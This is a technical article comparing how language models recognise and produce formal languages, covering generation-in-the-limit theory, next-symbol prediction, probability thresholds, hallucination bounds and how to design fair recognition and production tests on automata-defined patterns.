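Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by looking for critical candidates. A candidate is critical if it contains all the examples so far and lies entirely inside every earlier candidate that contains them. After t examples, the producer considers the first t candidates, takes the last critical one, and writes a member of it that has not appeared.

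This works because any candidate listed before the true language drops out when an example appears that it lacks. After finitely many examples, all the earlier candidates that remain contain the whole true language, which is therefore critical from then on. Any critical candidate further down the list must lie inside the true language, so the producer can safely write from that candidate, although it gets no confirmation that this point has been reached.

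### All strings of a's, or all but one

Suppose the unknown language contains either every string of one or more a's, or every such string except one. The learner does not know whether a string is missing or, if one is, how long it is.

The producer can always write the shortest string that it has neither seen nor written before. For example, suppose the string of length 3 is missing and the examples arrive with lengths 2, 5, 1 and then 4. The producer writes strings of lengths 1, 3, 4 and 6. The string of length 3 is an error. Nobody tells the producer this, but it never writes the same string twice and at most one string is missing, so it makes at most one error.

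A learner that has to identify the language must guess a complete rule after each example, such as "all" or "all but length 7". An opponent can defeat any such learner. It begins by holding back length 1 and showing lengths 2, 3, 4 and so on. If the learner never guesses "all but length 1", the opponent continues forever, and the learner fails to identify exactly the language it was shown.

If the learner does guess "all but length 1", say after seeing length 4, the opponent shows length 1, then holds back length 5 and shows 6, 7, 8 and so on until the learner guesses "all but length 5". The opponent then shows length 5 and holds back the next length that has not appeared. If this continues forever, every string eventually appears, so the language is "all", but the learner has wrongly guessed infinitely many times that a string is missing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the same kind of argument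 for sequences of evenly spaced integers.

The reason is Angluin's condition, which, as Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) explain in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, requires each language to have a finite "tell-tale" set of members that lets a learner distinguish it from the other candidates. The language "all" has no such set, because any finite set of examples also fits "all but length k" for every k greater than the length of the longest example.

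Identification requires one final rule that is correct for every string, but the learner's answer for each string can stop changing even if it never reaches such a rule. Suppose the learner always guesses that the shortest string it has not seen is the missing one. If length 3 is missing, its rule is correct once lengths 1 and 2 have appeared, and it stays correct. If nothing is missing, the rule always wrongly rejects one string, but the rejected string is replaced by longer ones as more strings appear. The learner accepts a string of length 50 from the moment it appears. At any time the rule is wrong about at most two strings, so the learner could score almost perfectly on a test without ever reaching a correct rule.

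The result also depends on the learner seeing only members. If the learner also sees labelled non-members, it can guess "all" until the missing string appears and then switch permanently to the correct rule. Charikar and Pabbaraju note that identification becomes possible for many collections when the learner can ask whether a string belongs. The theorem therefore does not apply to recognisers that learn from labelled members and non-members, such as those Butoi and colleagues trained.

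### Writing the whole language

The producer's advantage shrinks when it has to cover the whole language. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) let the producer output a set of strings after each example. From some point on, this set must contain every member of the language that has not yet appeared and no strings from outside the language. They prove that a producer can achieve this exactly when a learner can identify the language.

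A weaker requirement lets the producer's set leave out finitely many members of the language. In the example with a's, the producer can meet it by offering, after t examples, all unseen strings longer than t symbols. Once t reaches the missing length, all of these strings are in the language. But Kalavasis and colleagues show that no producer can meet even this requirement for the collection of all regular languages.

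Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm gives up coverage to avoid errors, since it may write from smaller and smaller parts of the true language. Charikar and Pabbaraju show that this trade-off is sometimes unavoidable. They construct a collection of regular languages for which no producer can both eventually stop making errors and, if the examples end, go on to write every remaining string in the language.

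### How many examples a producer needs

The main theorem guarantees eventual success but sets no limit on how many examples that takes. For finite lists of candidates, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove the stronger result that some fixed number of different examples is enough, whichever language the opponent picks and whichever members it shows. For example, if the candidates are "all strings" and "strings of even length", the producer needs no examples, because it can simply write strings of even length. A learner that has to name the language cannot rely on any fixed number, because a million strings of even length would still fit both candidates.

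Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove that no program can calculate a sufficient number of examples for every pair of context-free grammars that each describe an infinite language, although such a number exists for every pair. Their paper, *Language Generation in the Limit*, has the same main title as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's.

The difficulty comes from strings that the two languages share. Suppose they share exactly 1,000 strings and the opponent shows all of them. Any new string then lies outside at least one language, so the producer cannot be sure its answer is correct until it sees another example.

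Arenas and colleagues show how to turn any computer program into two grammars that share exactly 2ᵗ strings if the program stops after t steps. Suppose someone could calculate that 1,000 examples are enough for these grammars. If the program stopped after ten or more steps, the grammars would share at least 1,024 strings, too many for 1,000 examples to be enough. The program must therefore stop within nine steps or never stop, and running it for nine steps would show which. No method can determine whether every program stops, so no method can calculate the number of examples for every pair of grammars.

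For regular languages, a program can calculate how many examples are enough, but the number may be huge. For two languages over a two-letter alphabet, each with a ten-state automaton, the general upper bound is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ examples. Arenas and colleagues construct families of regular languages that need nearly as many examples as the general bound allows. These are worst cases, in which the opponent shows the least helpful members.

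### The generative AI paradox

West and colleagues (2023) made the first empirical statement of the view in *The Generative AI Paradox*. They proposed that models can learn to produce expert-like work without being equally able to understand it. They argued that training directly rewards a model for reproducing text, but rewards understanding only where it helps the model reproduce text.

"The Generative AI Paradox" compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 datasets that covered dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and inference. In one test, the models wrote answers and crowd workers judged whether these were acceptable. In another, the models chose the correct answer from a set of candidates. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. On 7 datasets, both models did.

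The gap grew when the wrong candidates were more convincing. On a summarisation dataset, GPT-4 always chose the correct summary when the wrong ones came from unrelated documents. Its accuracy fell to 19% with hard negatives, which contained subtle errors, while people remained accurate. To make the hard negatives, West and colleagues swapped up to two names or other details in a document and had GPT-4 summarise the altered version. GPT-4 therefore had to reject its own writing, and a bias towards its own style may explain part of the drop.

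These results compare models with people. A model can be worse than people at choosing answers and still be better at choosing them than at writing them. In the image tests, Midjourney produced a matching picture for 63% of the descriptions in one dataset. On the same dataset, the best of the separate models that judged pictures chose the right one of two 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 100% for people.

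West and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to write text that met exact requirements, such as a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft", seventh "beach" and tenth "math", and then asked it whether its text met them. Here GPT-4 was often better at judging than at writing. Such requirements are much closer to formal patterns than dialogue or summaries are, so this result is evidence against applying the paradox to formal patterns. Both language models are also several generations old.

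### Safe choices and memorised strings

A model that repeats a member from its training text may only have memorised it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan rule this out by requiring strings that have not appeared among the examples, but a model can produce new members without having learned much about the pattern. In the divisible-by-3 pattern, joining two members always gives another member, because the sum of two multiples of 3 is a multiple of 3. A model trained on abc and bbb can write abcbbb, bbbabc, abcabcabc and so on without limit, even if it hasn't learned the value of any letter. It still could not classify cb as a member and ca as a non-member. A fair test of production therefore has to measure how much of the language a model covers, as well as whether its strings are valid and new.

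A prompt can also restrict which strings the producer can choose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidate languages that both contain every string beginning with a. One also contains the odd-length strings beginning with b, and the other contains the even-length ones. A producer that begins every string with a never makes an error. But if the opponent has shown only strings beginning with a and then asks for one beginning with b, the producer can only guess whether its length should be odd or even. With suitable prompts the producer still succeeds eventually, but no fixed number of examples is enough.

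A checker could avoid errors in the same way if it were allowed to leave some strings unjudged. For the divisible-by-3 pattern, it could accept strings made only of a's and give no verdict on any others. It would never be wrong, but it would have learned no more about b and c than the model that writes only a's.

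## The view that the two are one ability measured in different ways

People who regard recognition and production as one ability start from the case of a model that gives a positive probability to every member of a language and zero to every other string. Sampling from such a model produces only members, and a program can recognise members by testing whether their probability is above zero. If a model seems to have only one of the two skills, proponents of this view suspect that it has learned the pattern incompletely or that one of the tests used its probabilities poorly.

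The argument concerns models that can produce the whole language, unlike the one that writes only a's under the divisible-by-3 pattern.

### Next-symbol sets

The next-symbol set of a prefix consists of its valid next symbols, including the end token if the prefix is itself a member. For example, take strings of brackets in which every bracket has its partner and at most two are open at once. The string `(())` passes through these sets:

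| Prefix so far | Symbols that may follow |
|---|---|
| nothing | `(` or end |
| `(` | `(` or `)` |
| `((` | `)` |
| `(()` | `(` or `)` |
| `(())` | `(` or end |

To check a string, a program looks for each symbol in the set for the prefix before it and rejects the string at the first symbol that is missing. It accepts the string if no symbol is missing and the set for the whole string contains the end token. To write a string, it keeps picking any symbol from the current set until it picks the end token. It cannot reach a dead end, because every symbol in a set leads to at least one member. The sets only have to be correct for prefixes of members, since neither procedure continues past an invalid symbol.

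*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) uses this link in its proofs. State space models are networks that read from left to right and update a fixed-length list of numbers at each symbol. If such a model outputs the correct sets, one extra layer can turn it into a recogniser by comparing each symbol with the set predicted just before it. A model that cannot recognise a language also cannot predict its sets, because it would sometimes be wrong about the end token.

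Sarrof and colleagues prove that, for regular languages, the two abilities coincide in a common model design that includes Mamba. With limited-precision numbers, these models can recognise and predict exactly the regular languages that don't require counting in cycles. They can recognise and predict repetitions of 01 at any length, but can do neither for the divisible-by-3 pattern.

Working out the sets from a recogniser can be much harder than the reverse, and for the knapsack pattern it is NP-hard.

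Next-symbol sets also give a learner more information than members alone. A learner that sees only strings of 1s can never rule out the pattern "any string of 0s and 1s", but a next-symbol set that lacks 0 rules it out immediately. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) proves that, for automata up to a given size, finitely many members labelled with their next-symbol sets are enough to identify the language.

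Sometimes one matching string is enough to learn the pattern, if it comes with the set of bits allowed next at each point. For the pattern "the second bit is 1 and the fourth bit is 0", the set after the first bit lacks 0, the set after the third lacks 1, and the other bits can be either 0 or 1. With only yes-or-no labels, the number of examples needed to learn such patterns grows in proportion to the length of the strings.

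In general, though, learning to predict the sets is as hard as learning to classify. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade take an automaton for strings of N bits and add at most N + 1 states so that only one of the next-symbol labels is informative. Predicting that label is as hard as predicting the original verdict. A fast way to learn the sets would therefore give a fast way to learn the verdicts, which is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

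### The probability of a whole string

Real language models give every string some probability, so a recogniser built from one needs a cut-off above zero. Setting that cut-off on the probability of the whole string can fail badly, even when the model is good at producing matching strings.

Let the pattern be "20 bits with an odd number of ones", which has 524,288 members. A model spreads 99% of its probability evenly over these members and divides the other 1% equally between two invalid strings, 00 and 11. It therefore writes a valid string 99% of the time. The individual probabilities are:

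each valid string: 0.99 / 524,288 ≈ 0.0000019  
00 and 11: 0.01 / 2 = 0.005 each

The invalid strings 00 and 11 are each about 2,600 times as probable as any valid string, so any cut-off that accepts a valid string also accepts them. The valid strings have low scores because so many of them share the 99%. A test could easily miss this problem by using only invalid strings with 20 bits. The model gives those a probability of zero, so the same score would classify every string in the test correctly.

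Hu and colleagues point out that if a language is infinite and any non-member has a positive probability, some members must have a lower one. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 200 strings can have a probability of 0.005 or more. If a non-member has a probability of 0.005, at most 199 members can score as high, and the infinitely many others must score lower.

Length is only one cause. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the language model GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", because people rarely write about more than one moon.

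Averaging over the steps of a string removes much of the effect of length, and it would rank the strings correctly in the odd-ones example. But one bad step has little effect on the average of a long string. If 99 steps have a probability of 0.5 and one has 0.001, the geometric mean is about 0.47, which is higher than the mean for a valid string with 0.4 at every step. Hu and colleagues tried averaging, and also corrected for how common the words were, with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B, but none of their scores separated grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences well.

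### A threshold at every step

In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) apply the cut-off to the probability of each symbol instead of the whole string. For a number ε above zero, they take the set of all strings in which every symbol, including the end token, has a probability of at least ε given the symbols before it. By their definition, a model generates a language if this set equals the language for some ε. They apply the cut-off to each symbol because the probability of a whole string has to approach zero as strings get longer.

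This repairs the odd-ones example. After 00 or 11, the model stops with a probability of about 0.02 and writes 0 or 1 with a probability of about 0.49 each. No step in any valid string has a probability below 0.49. The result depends on the cut-off:

| Cut-off ε | Strings that pass |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | All 524,288 members, plus 00 and 11 |
| 0.1 | Exactly the 524,288 members |
| 0.492 | Only the 262,144 members that begin with 01 or 10 |
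| 0.6 | None |

A similar rule can also improve the strings a model produces. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade note that common sampling methods already restrict the symbols available at each step. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable symbols, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen value p. With p = 0.95, the odd-ones model can no longer stop after 00 or 11, and its valid rate rises from 99% to 100%.

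When a model uses the same rule to write strings and to check them, it can write exactly the strings that pass its check. If the rule admits a wrong string or excludes a right one, it does so in both tasks.

Both tasks can also require the same memory. Hewitt and colleagues studied strings with several kinds of bracket and a limit on how many may be open at once. With two kinds of bracket and four open, there are 16 possible sequences, and each needs a different closing sequence. A model that produces these strings must distinguish all 16 in memory, and so must a model that recognises them, or it would accept a wrong closing sequence.

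### When the threshold fails

A per-step threshold works only if every valid step is more probable than the invalid steps it has to exclude. Suppose the odd-ones model begins with 1 only 1% of the time instead of half the time, and its other steps stay the same. Its valid rate is still 99%, but no single threshold works, because it must be 0.01 or lower to keep the members that begin with 1 and above 0.0198 to exclude 00. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 would also remove every member that begins with 1.

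A model that never makes an error can also fail the definition. Suppose it writes only a's and, after writing n of them, stops with probability 1/(n + 1). It can produce any string of one or more a's, but the chance of stopping shrinks as the string grows. A cut-off of 0.01 rejects every string of more than 99 a's, and any lower cut-off above zero also rejects all strings beyond some length.

The researcher also has to choose the cut-off, ε. Hewitt and colleagues note that the same model generates different languages at different values of ε, and that a low enough value can admit every string. Choosing a suitable value takes labelled strings or knowledge of the pattern, so part of the resulting recogniser's accuracy may come from the researcher.

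### How a writer's errors limit a classifier's errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect the errors a model makes when generating strings to those of a classifier built from its probabilities. They divide a finite set of plausible strings into two non-empty sets, the valid strings V and the errors E, and assume that the training distribution contains only valid strings. The model can be any probability distribution over the plausible strings.

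The classifier accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Half of its test strings come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability the model writes an error, and err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted strings and the total the training distribution gives them. When there are prompts, the fraction becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt, and the cut-off becomes 1 divided by that smallest number.

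The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, that string makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If the classifier rejects valid strings, the model must give all the strings it rejects, valid or not, about as much total probability as the training distribution does, to within δ. Each rejected string has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of the total, and the rest must go to errors.

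For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Since 1/365 is below the cut-off of 1/364, the classifier rejects every date and is wrong on the valid half of the test. No date passes, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.73%.

The inequality also implies that a model that rarely writes errors gives a good classifier, provided that δ is small and errors greatly outnumber valid strings. The converse does not follow, because a model that gives a good classifier can still write errors often. Suppose there are ten valid strings and a million errors, and the training distribution gives each valid string a probability of 10%. A model gives each valid string 5% and a single error the remaining 50%. The classifier accepts the valid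 strings and that one error, so on average it misclassifies one test string in two million. The model writes an error half the time, even though δ is zero.

The bound is also weak for patterns with many members. Suppose the plausible strings in the odd-ones example are all 20-bit strings plus 00 and 11. There are then almost as many valid strings as errors, so |V|/|E| is close to 1 and the right-hand side falls below zero. The classifier does no better than guessing, because every valid string has a probability just below the cut-off. It rejects all the valid strings and accepts 00 and 11, although the model produces valid strings 99% of the time.

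Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If δ were large, the model could lower its training loss just by rescaling the probabilities of the accepted strings. Later training can change this. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A model with a large δ can avoid errors even if its classifier is poor, for instance by always writing the same valid string.

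They take the result to show that producing valid strings is harder than classifying them. The result also supports the single-ability view, since both error rates come from the same probabilities. But it covers only this classifier. A model that states in words whether a string is valid, or one with a separately trained recognition head, may do better or worse.

### Production tasks as proxies for recognition

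If the two skills are the same, researchers can test whichever is more convenient. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) relied on this in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, when they trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks to compare architectures with classes of automata. They avoided training on members and non-members of a language because there is no general way to construct a sufficient finite set of non-members. They argue that variants of production "are as hard as their recognition counterpart" and are therefore good proxies for it.

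Delétang and colleagues used tasks with exactly one correct output for each input, such as reversing a string. They avoided ordinary next-token prediction because its correct probabilities depend on the lengths of the training strings. If a palindrome starts with a, the second letter must be a when the length is 2, but is equally likely to be a or b when the length is 3. A model that isn't given the length cannot give the right probabilities for both.

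The objection is that such a task may be much harder than recognising the strings in it. Any sequence of a's and b's is both a valid input and a valid output for reversal, so recognising either is trivial, but reversing a long string requires a stack, a memory in which only the most recent item is accessible. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that they rank tasks by the machine needed to compute the output, not by the languages of the inputs and outputs.

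Their position has some support. Recognising a string followed by a marker and its reversal also requires a stack, so the memory requirement carries over to a suitable recognition task. About half of their tasks, such as deciding whether the number of b's is even, have a one-symbol output and are already classification tasks. But two tasks that need the same memory may not be equally easy for a network to learn, and Butoi and colleagues found that the ranking of architectures changes when networks train directly as recognisers.

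### Models that are nearly right

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) made the two abilities equivalent by definition in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, where a model recognises a language if it correctly predicts the set of symbols that can come next at every position in a string. For a perfect model, this agrees with the usual meaning of recognition. For an imperfect one, it is a much stricter test than a single accept-or-reject decision, because one wrong set makes the whole string count as a failure.

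The same error rate can produce very different scores on different tests. Suppose a model tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd, and is right after 98% of prefixes, with independent errors. When it classifies a 50-bit string, it is right 98% of the time. If it writes random bits and sometimes stops when it has counted an odd number of ones, about 98% of its strings do have an odd number of ones. But to pass the next-symbol test on a 50-bit string, it has to be right after all 51 prefixes, including the empty one, which happens for only about 36% of strings.

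The same effect makes some published scores hard to interpret. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 bits with an even number of ones. The transformers passed the next-symbol test on 68.7% of strings in that range and on none of the strings of 52 to 100 bits. A model that predicted correctly after 90% of prefixes would pass on a 75-bit string only about once in 3,000 attempts, so the transformers could have scored zero even if their predictions were better than guesses.

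Other differences between the scores come from what the model has learned. Suppose the pattern is balanced brackets with no limit on depth, but no training string has more than ten brackets open at once. As Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal explain, a language model might learn either the unlimited pattern or one with a limit of ten, since both fit the data. If it learns the limited pattern, every string it writes is still valid, but as a checker it rejects every valid string that has more than ten brackets open at once.

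A valid rate weights each mistake by how often the model makes it when writing, while a recognition score weights it by how often the tester picks a string that reveals it. A model can therefore have a nearly perfect valid rate and still fail on a set of rare strings. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade looked for such strings by extracting automata from transformers trained on 11 regular languages. When a transformer had learned its language imperfectly, the extracted automaton revealed strings that the transformer's sampling rule wrongly allowed or excluded.

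Writing and checking are guaranteed to agree only when both use the same next-symbol probabilities and the same cut-off. A chatbot's verdict in words depends instead on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the question. In a perfect model, these would agree with the probabilities it uses to write the string. Ordinary training does not ensure this, as the weak agreement that Song and colleagues found in their tests suggests. Some researchers therefore train models specifically to make their answers and verdicts agree.

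## How to test recognition and production on the same patterns

A fair test uses the same patterns and string lengths for both tasks and grades both with the same program. For regular patterns, that program can be a finite automaton, which gives the correct answers for the recognition test and checks whether each string the model produces matches the pattern. Neither task then needs a human judge or a second language model, either of which might grade one task more strictly than the other.

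A test needs several patterns, because a well-known one may have appeared many times in a model's training data. Gupta and colleagues drew theirs at random from the 78,786 automata with three states and three symbols, so that familiar patterns were no more likely to be chosen than obscure ones. They tested each open model on 1,000 automata.

The recognition and production tests have to use strings of the same lengths because long strings are often harder. Butoi and colleagues trained their networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500, with about ten at each length. If a production test stopped at 40 symbols and the recognition test went up to 500, a gap between the scores might be due to length alone.

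### Choosing members and non-members

Butoi and colleagues describe a sampling procedure that needs only two programs for each pattern. One generates a random matching string of a given length, and the other checks whether a string matches. Each test string has a 50% chance of being a match.

To draw a member, the procedure first picks a length, with every length that has members equally likely, so that short strings don't dominate. It then draws a string of that length from the automaton, treating all the moves available in a state, including stopping, as equally likely. This makes some members more likely than others. For the pattern `a*b*` at length 5, which has six members, bbbbb makes up about 37% of the draws and aaaaa about 5%. *MLRegTest* (2023), a benchmark for learning regular languages, instead gives every member of a given length the same chance.

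For a non-member, the procedure uses one of two methods, with equal probability:

1. It picks a random length and fills it with random symbols.
2. It draws a member and makes a few random edits. It makes one edit half the time, two edits a quarter of the time, three an eighth of the time, and so on. Each edit inserts, replaces or deletes one symbol.

Either method can produce a member by accident, so the program checks each string and tries again if it matches the pattern. In the divisible-by-3 pattern, inserting or deleting an *a* never changes the sum, so about two in nine single edits produce another member. If nearly all strings are members, finding a non-member this way takes too long. Butoi and colleagues note that *MLRegTest* avoids this problem by building an automaton for the non-members and sampling from it.

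### Why near misses matter

Random non-members can be too easy to reject. A recogniser for the pattern that repeats 01 could check only that a string starts with 0 and ends with 1. It would accept every non-empty member and reject three quarters of random strings, but it would wrongly accept 011101, which is one edit away from the member 010101.

Butoi and colleagues measured how a transformer's errors depend on this distance, the smallest number of edits that would turn a non-member into a member. They used 50 non-members for each of two patterns, repeated 01 and brackets of two kinds nested at most three deep. The transformer did worst on non-members one or two edits from a member, although many of its training examples had been this close. One edit may undo another, so the distance can be lower than the number of edits the sampler made, and the experimenter has to calculate it from the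 automaton.

An overall score can hide this weakness. In the procedure above, edited non-members make up a quarter of the test, so a model that accepts all of them and gets everything else right scores 75%. In one pattern from the same study, each string lists moves around a ring of five positions and then gives the final position. All three kinds of network reached 93% at best, and all struggled with the strings that test whether a network has followed the moves, which are those with the right format but the wrong final position.

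*MLRegTest* includes separate test sets of paired strings, in which one string matches the pattern and the other, one edit away, does not. Networks generally do worse on these pairs than on random strings. For the divisible-by-3 pattern, every non-matching string is one edit away from a matching one, so random non-matching strings are just as close.

### Scoring the verdicts

Plain accuracy is misleading when most test strings match the pattern. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade sampled strings from language models and labelled each by whether it would also pass a stricter sampling rule. About 99.5% did, so a recogniser that accepted every string would have been about 99.5% accurate.

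Balanced accuracy corrects for this. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, used it to score yes-or-no questions about English sentences. It is the mean of two rates:

balanced accuracy = (share of members accepted + share of non-members rejected) / 2

A model that always outputs "yes" accepts every member and rejects no non-members, so it scores (1 + 0) / 2, or one half. A model that always outputs "no" scores the same.

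Balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off between yes and no, but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for every member and 0.8 for every non-member. It always answers yes, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, but its AUC is 1. If it gave every string 0.9, both measures would be 0.5. Reporting both therefore shows whether a model cannot tell the strings apart or just has a badly placed cut-off. Moving the cut-off to 0.85 would correct the first model's answers, but experimenters should choose a new cut-off using strings outside the test.

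An AUC can also use the probability the model gives to each string as its score. Ghosh and colleagues do this because the raw probabilities of members are hard to compare across models, which differ in vocabulary and earlier training. Each AUC compares only strings scored by the same model.

### Scoring the strings a model writes

The simplest measure of production is the valid rate, the share of written strings that are members. A model can get a perfect valid rate by repeating one safe answer. Suppose an experimenter asks a model 1,000 times for a string that repeats 01, with at most 40 symbols, and it always writes 0101:

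| Measure | What it counts | Score for always writing 0101 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid rate | Members among the strings written | 100% |
| Distinctness | Different strings among those written | 1 in 1,000 |
| Novelty | Valid strings that are absent from the training data and the prompt | 0% if 0101 was an example |
| Coverage | Members the model wrote at least once | 1 of 21 |

Even an ideal writer may not reach full coverage. The divisible-by-3 pattern has 81 members that are five symbols long. Drawing 81 times, with each member equally likely every time, gives about 51 different ones on average, so 51 is a fairer target than 81. At much longer lengths there are too many members to measure coverage this way, but an experimenter can count how many of the automaton's moves the strings use. The divisible-by-3 automaton has nine moves, and a model that writes only a's uses one of them.

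Restricting the request is the best protection against safe answers. For example, an experimenter can ask for a string of exactly 12 symbols that begins with 01010. The only correct continuation is 1010101. Adding 0101 instead gives a string that is too short and contains 00. The experimenter can use the automaton to check in advance that each request has an answer.

Gupta and colleagues use forced beginnings in their production task. The prompt shows 30 members of ten symbols each, followed by a five-symbol beginning that none of the examples share. The model has to complete the string with one to five more symbols. They also test a simple program that ignores the beginning and adds an ending that is common among the examples. If every string ending in `a` is a member, that program can succeed every time. An experimenter can guard against this by choosing patterns where the right ending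 depends on the beginning, and using the same number of beginnings that lead to each state. In the divisible-by-3 pattern, any fixed ending is then right only a third of the time.

A fuller measure compares the model's probabilities with a known distribution. Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, argue that scoring a language model as a classifier misses what it is, a probability distribution over strings. They trained networks on strings from random automata with known probabilities and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

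D = sum over all strings x of p(x) × log₂(p(x) / q(x))

Here p is the true distribution and q is the model's. The divergence is zero if they are identical, and infinite if q gives zero probability to any string that has nonzero probability under p. For example, suppose p gives the 81 members equal probability. A model that writes a non-member 10% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the members has a divergence of 0.15 bits. A model that writes only members but never begins with c has an infinite divergence, despite its higher valid rate.

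This measure requires access to the model's probabilities and a correct distribution to compare them with. A chatbot asked to "write a member" has no correct distribution to match, so valid rate and coverage are better measures for it.

### Putting both scores on one scale

A raw recognition score and a raw valid rate are not comparable, because guessing earns different amounts. In balanced recognition, guessing scores one half whatever the pattern. In production at a fixed length, a writer that picks random symbols succeeds as often as the pattern's density allows:

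| Pattern | Chance in balanced recognition | Chance in production |
|---|---|---|
| Odd number of ones | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Divisible by 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Repeated 01, even length n | 1/2 | 1/2ⁿ |

A writer choosing symbols at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing ten symbols of repeated 01. When the beginning is fixed, only the remaining symbols count, so the chance of completing the 12-symbol request above is 1 in 128.

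A chance-corrected score shows how far a model has moved from guessing towards the best possible result:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (best attainable score − chance)

Suppose a model has a balanced accuracy of 70% on the divisible-by-3 pattern and a valid rate of 65%. Recognition appears to be 5 points better. If the best attainable score is 100% in both tasks, the corrected scores are:

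recognition: (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40  
production: (0.65 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.475

Production is now ahead of recognition. One interpretation is that the model gets 40% of the recognition items and 47.5% of the production items right without luck, and guesses on the rest.

The best attainable score can be below 100% when a prompt gives only examples, since several patterns may fit them. Gupta and colleagues estimate the limit with a program that lists every three-state automaton consistent with the examples and picks the completion that most of these automata accept. If that program succeeded 80% of the time, the corrected production score above would rise to 0.68. The recognition score would need its own limit, estimated by a majority vote of the same automata on each test string.

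It is safer to measure chance performance than to assume it. Gupta and colleagues expected random completions to succeed half the time across their automata, but their selection of test cases slightly favoured automata with more accepting states. They therefore measured how often random completions succeeded on the same test.

Chance correction does not remove the effect of errors that add up over long strings. For repeated 01, the probability of matching the pattern by chance is close to zero at ten symbols, so the correction hardly changes the score for strings of that length or longer. Results at each length show the effect better than an average across lengths.

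For some patterns, an experimenter can make the two tasks almost identical. In the recognition task, the model sees abcaa and abcab and picks the one that matches the pattern. In the production task, it sees abca and chooses whether to add a or b. Random guessing is right half the time in both tasks, and the same calculation solves both. Limiting production to two choices removes much of what makes free production difficult, so this works best as an extra test.

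### Confounds and how to control them

A gap can also arise because one prompt gives more information than the other. In Gupta and colleagues' second task, the prompt shows one string of 30 symbols with a correct verdict after each of the first 29, and the model gives the last verdict. These labels reveal much more about the automaton's states than the 30 complete members in the production task. Gupta and colleagues designed the second task for that reason, but a difference between the two scores would not isolate the difference between judging and writing. To isolate it, both prompts should contain the same description, examples and labels, and differ only in the final question.

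Recognition results also depend on how the model is asked for a verdict. Hu and Levy tested six versions of Flan-T5 and GPT-3, all from before 2023, and compared the models' answers to prompted questions with the probabilities the models assigned directly to words and sentences. The direct probabilities usually did as well or better, and Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

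Results from newer models complicate this advice. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters on 282 pairs of English sentences that differed only in which word was emphasised. Small models did better when tested by probability. Asking Gemma 4 31B to choose between the two sentences gave the best result, 95.3%, and yes-or-no questions generally gave worse results than these choices. When Pasternak marked emphasis with random punctuation instead of capitals or italics, accuracy fell more for string probabilities than for choices between sentences. Strings from a formal language are also unlike ordinary text, so a test that uses only probability may underestimate a large model.

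A string with a higher probability is also not necessarily grammatical, according to *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026). A model may give 010101 a higher probability than 011101 just because regular sequences are common. An experimenter can check for this by removing the pattern from the prompt and repeating the test. Pasternak similarly removed the context that made one sentence better than the other. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, which revealed a small bias in the sentences. Pasternak also showed each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second answer.

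Some replies contain no clear verdict or string. If 100 attempts at production give 60 members, 20 non-members and 20 replies that the grading program cannot read, the valid rate is 60%. Leaving out the unreadable replies raises it to 75%. The same rule should apply to both tasks, and the simplest rule is to count unreadable replies as failures and report how many there were. A fixed answer format makes them less common. When Song and colleagues measured the probabilities of answers, they added "My answer is" to the prompt so that the next token would be the answer.

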